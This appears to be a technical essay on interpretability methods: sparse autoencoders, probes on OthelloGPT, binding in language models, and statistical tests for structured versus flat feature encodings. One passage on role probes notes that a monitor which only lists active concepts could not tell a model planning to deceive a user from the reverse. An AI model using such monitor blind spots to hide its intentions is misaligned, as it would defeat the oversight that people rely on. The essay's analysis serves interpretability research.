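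Echoes may be another reason why the best direction for predicting a model's behaviour is sometimes not the best for changing it. A probe trained only on the last words of prompts might learn to detect toxicity along Av. But if the model's next word depends mainly on v, subtracting Av would do little to make the output less toxic.

Wattenberg and Viégas also warn that searches for features may miss relations completely. An SAE may find "inspiring" and "architecture" but miss "inspiring architecture" because the combination is too rare. A network might also link two words by giving them matching tags, much as a database uses an ID number to link two records. If the tags are arbitrary and change from text to text, only the match between them carries information. An SAE may then find no consistent direction for a tag, and a latent that did respond to one would have no describable meaning. They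 call such hidden information dark matter, a term Engels and colleagues later used for a different thing, SAE error. Wattenberg and Viégas say that all these arguments are conjectural.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2024 that even a perfect list of directions might not describe a network. He calls the opposite view the strong feature hypothesis. It holds that all features are directions (the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis) and that each direction stands for a simple concept people can understand. If both claims are true, researchers could in principle understand a network by listing all its features.

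Smith doubts that there is a natural set of simple concepts. "Dog" could be a simple concept or a compound of many breeds. He compares an ever longer list of latents to the numbering scheme of a Borges character, who gives each number its own name and so loses everything that makes a number system useful. Some directions might also hold internal variables that correspond to nothing in the input or output, such as a count of the steps a computation has completed.

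His main argument is that a network can represent something without having a direction for it. He takes this from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit from tacit representation. A chess program might store the rule for how knights move and look it up when needed, but something must still apply the rule. A second rule for applying the first would itself need to be applied, so some machinery must eventually behave correctly without looking up a rule. Similarly, AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, might choose a move because a deep search found better positions after it. Some variable must record the choice, but the reasons for it may exist only in the search as a whole.

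If Smith is right, the missing London boroughs are weaker evidence of undiscovered features than Templeton and colleagues supposed. A model could name a borough through the combined effect of many weights, without having a direction for it. But once the model has read or chosen the name, its activations must somehow distinguish that borough from the others. Smith's argument therefore seems stronger for rules and procedures than for names that appear in the text.

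In a discussion of the essay, Smith said that a mechanism that is hard to describe using directions would be evidence against the hypothesis. He added that its defenders could still rescue it by loosening the definition of a feature, and that a vague hypothesis is hard to disprove. He later wrote that he should have been more confident and called the hypothesis wrong. His arguments are a good reason not to assume that a long list of latents is complete, but they don't show how much is missing.

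### An Othello board in product form

Board games make it easier to test for shared parts because researchers know what the parts should be. OthelloGPT is a transformer with eight layers of width 512 that learned to predict the next legal move from the move lists of 20 million games. Linear probes could read the board from its activations with 99% accuracy. The probes classify each of the 64 squares as empty, the current player's or the opponent's, using one direction for each possible state of each square, or 192 in total.

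In May 2026, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested whether these directions have a common structure. They treated the squares as roles and the three states, which they call colours, as fillers. Their probe works as follows:

1. Each square s has a vector $r_s$ of length $d_r$, and each colour c has a vector $f_c$ of length $d_f$.
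2. A linear map turns the activation vector into a table B with $d_r$ rows and $d_f$ columns.
3. The score for colour c on square s is $r_s^{\top} B f_c$, and the probe predicts the colour with the highest score.

Training sets the square vectors, the colour vectors and the map together. With 52-dimensional squares and two-dimensional colours, the probe was 99% accurate on the seventh layer. It has

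$$64 \times 52 + 3 \times 2 + 52 \times 2 \times 512 = 56{,}582$$

parameters, while the linear probes have 192 × 512 = 98,304. It also yields a direction for each square and colour, and these directions closely matched those of the separately trained linear probes.

The researchers then edited the model's internal board in 1,000 test positions. In each, they emptied an occupied square or switched its colour, using only changes that left a legal board with a different set of legal moves. They replaced the old colour vector with the new one in that square's part of the table, converted the difference back into an activation vector and added it at every layer. The model's predictions then matched the legal moves on the altered board with almost no errors, even after edits to several squares at once.

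Adding the ordinary linear probe directions worked about as well. For both methods, the researchers tried many edit strengths on each position. The experiment is good evidence that the model uses these directions to choose moves, but it gives no reason to prefer the product form over a plain list of directions.

### Checking for shared structure

A probe in product form can succeed even if the squares share nothing. Let $w_{s,c}$ be the linear probe direction for colour c on square s. The probe uses a softmax, which turns the three scores for a square into probabilities and ignores any amount added equally to all three. We can therefore subtract the average of the three directions from each one. The centred directions sum to zero, so two of them determine the third. Now make these choices:

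- the colour vectors are (1, 0) for the current player, (0, 1) for the opponent and (−1, −1) for empty;
- each square vector has 64 entries, with a 1 in the square's own place and zeros elsewhere;
- row s of the table B contains the readings of the activation vector h along the first two centred directions for square s.

For every square and colour,

$$r_s^{\top} B f_c = \langle w_{s,c}, h\rangle$$

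with the centred directions on the right. This works for any 64 sets of centred probes, including probes for 64 unrelated questions with three answers each. Lee and colleagues explain in an appendix that a probe with 64-dimensional squares only rewrites the linear probes, so its accuracy is no evidence of sharing.

The redundant direction also exaggerates the reduction in parameters. Linear probes need only two directions per square, or 128 × 512 = 65,536 parameters. The product probe has 58% as many parameters as the original 192 directions, but 86% as many as these 128.

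Evidence of sharing therefore has to come from the compression below 64 dimensions and from the geometry of the learned vectors. The compression turns out to be weak evidence, because some interference does no harm when the probe only has to pick the best of three colours. Suppose the squares are independent, the colours are equally common, and a linear map can recover each square's colour vector exactly. Let the colour vectors have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart. Squeezing the 64 squares evenly into 52 dimensions leaves 52/64 ≈ 0.81 of the correct colour vector in each reading. The interference in any given direction has a standard deviation of

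$$\sqrt{\frac{0.81 \times 0.19}{2}} \approx 0.28$$

A particular wrong colour wins only if the interference towards it exceeds 0.81 × sin 60° ≈ 0.70, or about 2.5 standard deviations. With two wrong colours and roughly normal interference, the accuracy is about 99%, the same as the product probe achieved on OthelloGPT. So representations of the 64 squares that share no parts could produce the same result.

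One of Lee and colleagues' controls supports this. They replaced OthelloGPT's activations with sums of random vectors, one for each combination of square and colour, so the directions had no shared parts. A product probe trained on these sums was also 99% accurate. If this probe was as compressed as the main one, high accuracy after compression isn't evidence that a network shares parts between squares.

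Lee and colleagues also compared their probe with truncated singular value decomposition, a general compression method that keeps the k directions that best reproduce the linear probes' weights. At k = 80, this method used about as many parameters as the product probe but was only 85% accurate. It reached 99% at k = 120. The comparison favours the product probe for reasons that have little to do with Othello. With the same number of parameters, the product probe can use 52 × 2 = 104 directions of the activation space. By the calculation above, keeping only 80 of the 128 directions that unrelated squares need would give about 89% accuracy, not far from the reported 85%. The product probe could also adapt to its bottleneck during training, while the general method compressed probes that were already trained. At k = 120, the compressed weights take 84,480 parameters, more than the 65,536 that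 uncompressed probes need.

The square vectors are better evidence. About 60% of their nearest neighbours belonged to adjacent squares on the board, considerably more than in the controls. The number of rows and columns between two squares explained 54% of the variance in their vectors' similarity, compared with 24% for the control with random directions and 3% for a probe trained on boards with randomly coloured squares. So the statistics of real games account for some of the geometry, but OthelloGPT's activations add a good deal more.

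This suggests that OthelloGPT represents neighbouring squares in similar ways, but it doesn't necessarily store squares and colours as separate parts and bind them. Neighbouring squares often have related colours, so the model might have given them overlapping directions for the same reason that the autoencoder in the word experiments aligned "Christmas" with "December". Lee and colleagues claim only that the directions have a product form, not that the model computes tensor products or has separate subspaces for squares and colours. A harder test would be to predict the directions for combinations of square and colour left out of the probe's training data.

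### Tags and roles in language models

A transformer can avoid part of the binding problem because it has a separate activation vector for each token. In "a red square and a blue circle", the vector at "square" can represent red and the vector at "circle" can represent blue. The model still needs a way to connect words that are further apart.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that models use matching tags, called binding IDs. Suppose a text states that Box Z contains coffee and Box M contains a stone. The model adds one tag to its activations for "Box Z" and "coffee", and a different tag to those for "Box M" and "stone". To answer a question about Box Z, it retrieves the item with the same tag. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the positions of the activations for the two contents, the model still matched each with its original box,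 as this account predicts. A thousand items and ten tags make 1,010 parts, which are enough for 10,000 combinations of an item and a tag.

The tags may be less arbitrary than Wattenberg and Viégas feared. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found a subspace that mainly encodes the order in which entities and attributes appear, and changing an activation within this subspace changed which items the model paired. An SAE could in principle find a direction for "third item in the list" that people could understand.

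But order is only part of the mechanism. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks. Position worked well for items near the beginning or end of the context but was unreliable in the middle. The models also used a lexical mechanism, which finds an item through the word paired with it, and a reflexive one, which points directly to the item. A single set of shared tags therefore doesn't fully explain how these models bind entities.

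There is also evidence that models share role information between words. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) gave three language models sentences in which, for example, a doctor either treats someone or receives treatment. They varied the word order and grammatical construction so that neither revealed the role. Linear probes distinguished the two roles almost perfectly, even when tested on a pair of people absent from their training data. The probes could not have done this if the models represented the roles with unrelated directions for each person.

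Dawlah and colleagues then looked for roles in what other researchers call the verbalizable workspace. This is a small part of the activation vector, built from directions that each make the model more likely to produce a particular word. Probes for roles did worse there than in a random subspace of the same rank. The same concepts appear in "the model plans to deceive the user" and "the user plans to deceive the model", so a monitor that only lists active concepts could not tell the two sentences apart. This is a real case of the hidden relations Wattenberg and Viégas warned about, but the workspace is not an SAE dictionary, and SAEs may do better.

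Zhang and McCoy tested whether models' representations of whole sentences have tensor product form. Their sentences follow the pattern "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs, which allows about 29,000 combinations. They trained an encoder to predict each model's activation vector as a sum of three bound pairs, for the subject, verb and object. The predictions explained over 90% of the variance in three embedding models and over 60% in three language models. For the language models, they used the vector at the full stop. They also fitted vectors of this form to small recurrent networks that copied or reversed lists of six numbers. When they replaced the networks' own vectors with the fitted ones, the output was still correct 99.97% of the time.

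These results are good evidence that the parts of a sentence or list contribute roughly separately and that their contributions add up. They do not show that "chef" contributes something in common as subject and as object. If the filler vectors have 77 or more dimensions, the encoder can give "chef" unrelated vectors in the two roles, for the same reason that 64-dimensional square vectors can reproduce any set of Othello probes. A good fit using filler vectors with far fewer dimensions would be more convincing, as long as unrelated vectors did not fit equally well. Evidence from other models is mixed. Wattenberg and Viégas describe the results of one search for such binding in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, as largely negative.

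The evidence for shared parts is clearer in some small models. Lee and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Adam Shai and colleagues that transformers can learn separate representations of the independent variables that generate their training data. Lee and colleagues also describe a transformer that Xiaoyan Bai and colleagues trained to multiply multi-digit numbers. It represents the ten digits as the corners of a pentagonal prism. A corner's position around the pentagon encodes the digit's remainder after division by 5, and which of the two pentagons it is on encodes whether the digit is odd or even. Together they identify the digit, so probes could find ten digit directions even though the three-dimensional arrangement is built from only two parts.

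## Tests that separate structured from unstructured encodings

Suppose researchers study how a language model represents coloured shapes. They choose 10 shapes and 10 colours, collect texts about each of the 100 pairs, and average the activation vectors for each pair at one layer. If probes can identify every pair, a flat count, which treats each pair as a separate feature, gives 100 features. But the 100 averages might be built from 10 shape vectors and 10 colour vectors, or from products of shorter vectors. These encodings would give different results when researchers count dimensions, leave out some of the pairs, or change one part inside the model.

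### Counting dimensions

If the model adds a shape vector to a colour vector, the average for shape i and colour j is

$$h_{ij} = s_i + c_j$$

Centring the averages means subtracting the mean of all 100. If each average is the sum of a shape vector and a colour vector, this has the same effect as centring the ten shape vectors and the ten colour vectors separately. Each centred set sums to zero and so spans at most 9 dimensions, which means the 100 averages span at most 9 + 9 = 18. If each pair has its own direction, the centred averages can span 99. If the model multiplies three-dimensional shape vectors by two-dimensional colour vectors, as in a tensor product representation, it represents each pair as a table of six numbers, so the averages span at most 6 dimensions.

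Other versions of these encodings are harder to tell apart. Adding three-dimensional shape vectors to two-dimensional colour vectors gives at most 5 dimensions, hardly different from 6, and multiplying ten-dimensional vectors can give 99. It helps to remove each shape's average over all colours, $\bar h_{i\bullet}$, and each colour's average over all shapes, $\bar h_{\bullet j}$:

$$h_{ij} - \bar h_{i\bullet} - \bar h_{\bullet j} + \bar h$$

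Here $\bar h$ is the mean of all 100 averages. Only what is specific to each pair remains.

| Encoding | Dimensions after centring | Dimensions after also removing shape and colour averages |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour vectors add | at most 18 | 0 |
| Product of 3-dimensional shapes and 2-dimensional colours | at most 6 | at most 6 |
| Own direction for each pair | up to 99 | up to 81 |

With real data, the averages nearly always span all 99 dimensions, because each average contains some random error from the choice of texts. Researchers therefore usually count how many principal components are needed to explain most of the variance, often 95%. Even this count is sensitive to noise. Suppose the encoding is additive, with equal variance in its 18 dimensions, but a tenth of the total variance is noise spread evenly over all 99. Explaining 95% of the variance takes about 50 components.

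Similarity between texts has the opposite effect. If most texts about stars concern the night sky and most texts about hearts concern love, the averages for all the star pairs reflect the same topic. The model then seems to have a vector for each shape even if it gives every pair an unrelated direction. Using the same sentence for every pair removes the difference in topic, but all the star pairs still share the word "star", so a network that only added up word vectors would be classed as additive.

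Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, avoided this problem by giving each combination of symbols its own token. They generated data from five hidden processes running in parallel. At each step, three processes each emitted one of three symbols and two each emitted one of four. The network received only the token for that combination, one of 432 possible tokens. To predict the next token, it had to keep track of the state of every process, which takes two numbers per process. It could store the five states separately, in 10 dimensions, or represent their combinations jointly, in $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions.

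During training, the number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance fell to about 10, while a joint representation would have needed 135. The network in the main experiment was 120 wide, so it had no room for the joint version, but networks 480 wide gave similar results. Linear maps from the activations also recovered the states of each process. This is strong evidence that small transformers can find parts that nothing in the tokens reveals.

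Shai and colleagues also generated data for which storing the states separately loses information. Networks still learned to store them separately first and only gradually added dimensions. A partly trained network may therefore look more structured than it would later.

### Predicting pairs left out of the fit

An additive encoding makes it possible to predict one pair from others:

$$h_{\text{blue square}} = h_{\text{red square}} - h_{\text{red circle}} + h_{\text{blue circle}}$$

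A less noisy version of the test fits all the shape and colour vectors to 99 pairs, predicts the hundredth, and repeats this for every pair. If the encoding is additive, the only error is noise. Researchers can estimate how much noise to expect by dividing the texts about a pair into two halves and comparing their averages. If every pair has an unrelated vector of the same length, the additive prediction's squared error is about 22% larger than that of guessing the mean of the other 99 pairs.

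Similar pairs can also make this test misleading. If the colours include both red and crimson, the average for "red square" is already a good guess for "crimson square", whether or not the model has separate colour vectors. A fair test would compare the additive prediction with one copied from the most similar pair, and would hold out near-duplicates together.

Failure is also hard to interpret when the test relies on probes or SAEs. In the synthetic experiments of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, the target feature appeared only with features from the first half of the feature list in the training data, and only with features from the second half in the test data. A probe could therefore learn to treat any feature from the second half as a sign that the target was absent, which would be wrong in the test.

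SAEs did not solve this problem. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained four types of SAE, and classifiers that used the SAE latents had no consistent advantage over classifiers that used the raw activations. To find out why, they kept the directions that an SAE had learned but replaced its single encoding step with a full sparse search for each input. This hardly improved recovery of the true features, even when the search started from the SAE's own values. The earlier results showed that the search works well with the true directions, so the SAEs failed mainly because of the directions they had learned.

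The sparse search that learns its own directions without an SAE improved with more data. With 100 features, 10 active at a time, in 47 dimensions, the correlation between its recovered values and the true ones rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 once it had 1,000 training examples. SAEs did not match the search, however many examples they had. But with 5,000 features, the directions the search learned had an average cosine of only about 0.25 with the true ones.

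In these experiments, every activation vector was a sum of feature directions, so new combinations were fully predictable from familiar parts, yet probes and SAEs still failed on them. So if an SAE trained on a language model fails on "blue square" after seeing other blue things and other squares, that is poor evidence that the model gives each pair its own direction. Predicting averages is a safer test because the researchers supply the shape and colour labels and don't have to discover the directions from mixtures.

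Nobody seems to have run a large test of this kind on language. Barin-Pacela and colleagues say that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text. Dawlah and colleagues took a small step in this direction with probes that recognised who treats whom for people absent from the probes' training data.

### Structure that comes from the probe

A sufficiently flexible probe can find almost any pattern it is trained to find. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure this flexibility. They gave each word a random label, the same one wherever the word occurred, and trained probes to predict the labels, which a probe can do only by memorising them. If a probe does nearly as well on random labels as on a real property such as part of speech, its accuracy on the real property is weak evidence of how the model organises that property.

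For the coloured shapes, a control task could assign "yes" or "no" at random to each of the 100 pairs. If the averages span 99 dimensions, a linear probe can separate the averages perfectly for any assignment. If they span 18, it can do so for fewer than one assignment in a billion. The reason is easiest to see with four pairs. In an additive encoding,

$$h_{\text{red square}} + h_{\text{blue circle}} = h_{\text{red circle}} + h_{\text{blue square}}$$

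so any linear reading has the same total on both sides. It can't be positive for both pairs on the left and negative for both on the right.

A control task can therefore also test dimension, as long as researchers check the probe on new texts about the same pairs. Otherwise the probe could succeed by memorising noise in the averages. But success on random labels would not prove that training gave each pair its own direction, since even a wide layer with random weights can make combinations of its inputs linearly readable.

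A suitable control for the additive fit is to shuffle which average belongs to which pair and fit the shape and colour vectors again. With 100 unrelated directions of equal length, shape and colour averages explain about 18% (18/99) of the variance by chance, so a real additive encoding has to explain far more.

Comparing a network with an untrained copy shows how much of a result comes from the input. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues, who trained SAEs on a transformer that had learned from records of chess games. Rebuilding the board from the best SAE latents scored 0.85 out of 1, compared with 0.01 for an untrained transformer. At the trained model's first layer, the score was 0.52, but it dropped to 0.01 when the researchers ignored pieces still on their starting squares. Early in a game, most of the board can be guessed from the rules of chess, and the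 frequencies of shapes and colours might similarly help a random guess at them.

Comparisons between probes also have to match their size. In a layer of width 4,096, probes for 100 separate pairs have 409,600 parameters. A product probe with three-dimensional shapes and two-dimensional colours has

$$10 \times 3 + 10 \times 2 + 6 \times 4096 = 24{,}626$$

That is 94% fewer, but almost all of the saving comes from using only six dimensions of the layer. A flat probe restricted to six dimensions has 100 × 6 + 6 × 4,096 = 25,176 parameters. It differs from the product probe only in how it places the 100 pairs within those dimensions, using 600 numbers where the product probe uses 50. The evidence for a product is therefore that the 50 numbers work about as well as the 600.

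To show structure, a probe must also have too few dimensions to reproduce any set of separate probes. Lee and colleagues tried a second Othello probe that divides each square's vector into a row part and a column part. With eight dimensions for the rows and eight for the columns, it has 64 dimensions for 64 squares, so it can reproduce any set of unrelated square probes.

### Exchanging one part

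All the tests so far describe the activations without showing whether the rest of the model depends on their structure. To find out, researchers can change the colour and leave the shape alone. They estimate the change from squares,

$$\delta = h_{\text{blue square}} - h_{\text{red square}}$$

and add δ to the activation vector for a text about a red circle.

Let δ be the vector for a blue square minus the vector for a red square. In an additive encoding, adding δ to the vector for a red circle gives exactly the vector for a blue circle. If each pair instead has its own direction, of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the sum gives readings of 1 for "red circle", 1 for "blue square", −1 for "red square" and 0 for "blue circle". In a product encoding, the right change depends on the shape, so δ will generally not work for circles. Researchers have to replace red with blue in the circle's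 part of the table, using colour vectors fitted without any blue circles.

The test must use combinations left out of the fit. Otherwise, directions fitted separately for each combination can also pass it, as they did in the Othello experiment, where the probes had trained on every combination of square and colour.

The question also matters, because adding δ might just make the word "blue" more likely in any context. A harder test would use a text that says blue shapes go in the left box and red ones in the right box. After the edit, the model should put the circle in the left box and still call it a circle.

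An edit that can replace the entire activation vector will succeed for any encoding, so a test must limit the size of the edit. Shi and colleagues describe an example from Makelov and colleagues, who studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Makelov and colleagues tested whether changing only a few SAE latents could have the same effect as substituting the activation from a different sentence. SAEs whose directions stayed at their random starting values did much worse than trained ones, although such SAEs can score nearly as well on less demanding tests.

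Interventions can also contradict a count based on variance. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues split a model's vectors for concepts into two components. The first was a few directions that make particular words more likely, and it typically accounted for 6–7% of the variance. Swapping this component between two concepts put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest, which held over 90% of the variance, did so in 5%. A rank test on such vectors would mostly measure the component that affects the answer less.

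A flat count can also be too high, because an SAE can use many latents for one direction that has little effect on the model's output. In another study that Shi and colleagues cite, an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for the direction with the highest variance at one point in a model. Changing that direction had no effect on the output except at the first token. An SAE trained to preserve the model's output used only two latents for it.

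### Comparing description lengths

Another approach treats each encoding as a way of compressing the activations and asks which needs the fewest bits. This is the minimum description length principle, and *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) applied it to SAEs. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, used it to compare ordinary SAEs with ones that activate whole groups of directions. With G groups, of which k are active, the cost of one activation vector is

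$$\log_2\binom{G}{k} + \text{bits for values} + \text{bits for error} + \frac{\text{bits for dictionary}}{\text{number of vectors}}$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to identify the active groups. If 32,768 directions form 8,192 groups of four, identifying 10 active groups takes about 108 bits, while identifying 40 active directions individually takes about 441. Larger groups leave less reconstruction error but need more bits for their values, so the total is smallest at some intermediate group size. Reconstruction error alone keeps falling as groups grow, so it has no such minimum.

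Fel and colleagues compared groups of directions with single directions in DINOv3, a vision model. They allowed an error of 20% of the variance, because the activations still worked almost as well for classifying images with errors up to that size. At every dictionary size and sparsity they tried, groups described the activations in fewer bits than single directions did, and groups of two to four were best. Groups that could use up to 16 dimensions used about three on average. This is good evidence that many of DINOv3's features have more than one dimension, though it's unclear whether the same is true of language models.

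The method is much less sensitive to shared parts. A flat dictionary needs $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits to name one of 100 equally common pairs of shape and colour. An additive dictionary needs the same total, with $\log_2 10$ bits for the shape and $\log_2 10$ for the colour. A sparsity penalty, by contrast, favours the flat dictionary, as in the earlier example of composed latents.

The additive dictionary's advantage is that it has 20 directions instead of 100. With 8 bits per number in a layer of width 4,096, this saves

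$$80 \times 4096 \times 8 \approx 2.6 \text{ million bits}$$

This saving is 2.6 bits per vector when spread over a million activation vectors, but only 0.0026 bits when spread over a billion. With a billion vectors, the flat dictionary gives a shorter total description if pair-specific details let it save even a hundredth of a bit per vector on the error. A comparison of total description length could therefore favour 100 directions even when 20 explain nearly everything. Reporting the dictionary's size separately from the number of bits used per vector would show this tradeoff.

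### Benchmarks with known features

Researchers can check any of these tests on synthetic activations, for which they know the right answer. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a benchmark for SAEs built from synthetic activations. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active at once on average. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is (as "golden retriever" requires "dog"), and sibling features exclude each other. Some features are also correlated, and a few are far more common than the rest.

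Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. The best type, Matryoshka SAEs, reached an F1 of about 0.88 at detecting the features that their latents matched. Linear probes trained with labels reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features. Matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations best but matched the features poorly. In a narrower layer, where the feature directions overlapped more, these SAEs reconstructed even better and matched even worse.

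Every feature in the benchmark is a single direction by construction, yet SAEs still fail on it. An SAE's failure on a real model is therefore not evidence that the model's features have richer structure.

In SynthSAEBench, related features tend to occur together, but they don't have related directions. The directions start out random, and an optional step then pushes them apart, so the direction for "dog" doesn't help predict the one for "golden retriever". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't model more complex geometry and mention feature manifolds as a possible extension. The benchmark can't show whether a method would detect parts that directions share, but it can reveal false alarms, such as a finding that one breed's direction is predictable from the others.

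Average activations would be misleading here. "Dog" is active in every example of every breed, so the averages for breeds share the dog direction even though the features' own directions are unrelated. Anyone who tests for structure has to specify whether they mean structure in the average activations or in the feature directions.

Fel and colleagues' synthetic data does include multi-dimensional features. They placed circles, spheres and other shapes in random subspaces and added a few of them together for each input. Their grouped SAEs recovered 93–97% of the variance of each feature's contribution, while a standard TopK SAE recovered about 53%. However, the subspaces are unrelated, so this benchmark also lacks combinations built from shared parts.

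A suitable benchmark would include three versions of the coloured shapes, one each with added, multiplied and unrelated vectors, all with the same frequencies and noise. Researchers could then measure how often each test gives the right answer. Even established tests are worth checking this way. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compared 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench with an artificial SAE that had the exact directions and values of 4,096 features. According to Shi and colleagues, 11 of the 35 outscored the artificial SAE on a common test of whether removing latents can remove a spurious correlation.

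### When to replace the flat count

Researchers would have good reason to replace 100 pair features with 20 shape and colour features if two tests succeeded. First, shape and colour vectors fitted to some pairs should predict the positions of the other pairs almost as accurately as a second sample of texts does, and much more accurately than the same method does in an untrained copy of the model. Second, a colour change estimated from some shapes should correctly alter the model's behaviour for the other shapes, including on questions that don't ask for the colour by name. For a product encoding, the restricted positions of the pairs should also work about as well as unrestricted positions in the same number of dimensions.

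A low number of dimensions is not enough to show that the encoding is structured, because similar texts can produce the same result. An accurate product probe, a shorter description, or an edit that works only for the pairs used to design it would not be enough either. If the additive prediction succeeds but the exchange fails, the 20 vectors summarize the activations well, but the model may still be reading the pairs separately. An SAE that finds 100 latents or fails on new combinations does not justify keeping the flat count, because both can happen when the true encoding is a simple sum.

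The answer may also be mixed. A model could represent almost every red square as red plus square but need an extra feature for Red Square in Moscow, because facts about the Kremlin don't follow from the colour or the shape. If the additive prediction worked for 99 pairs and failed only for Red Square, 21 would be a better count than 20 or 100.
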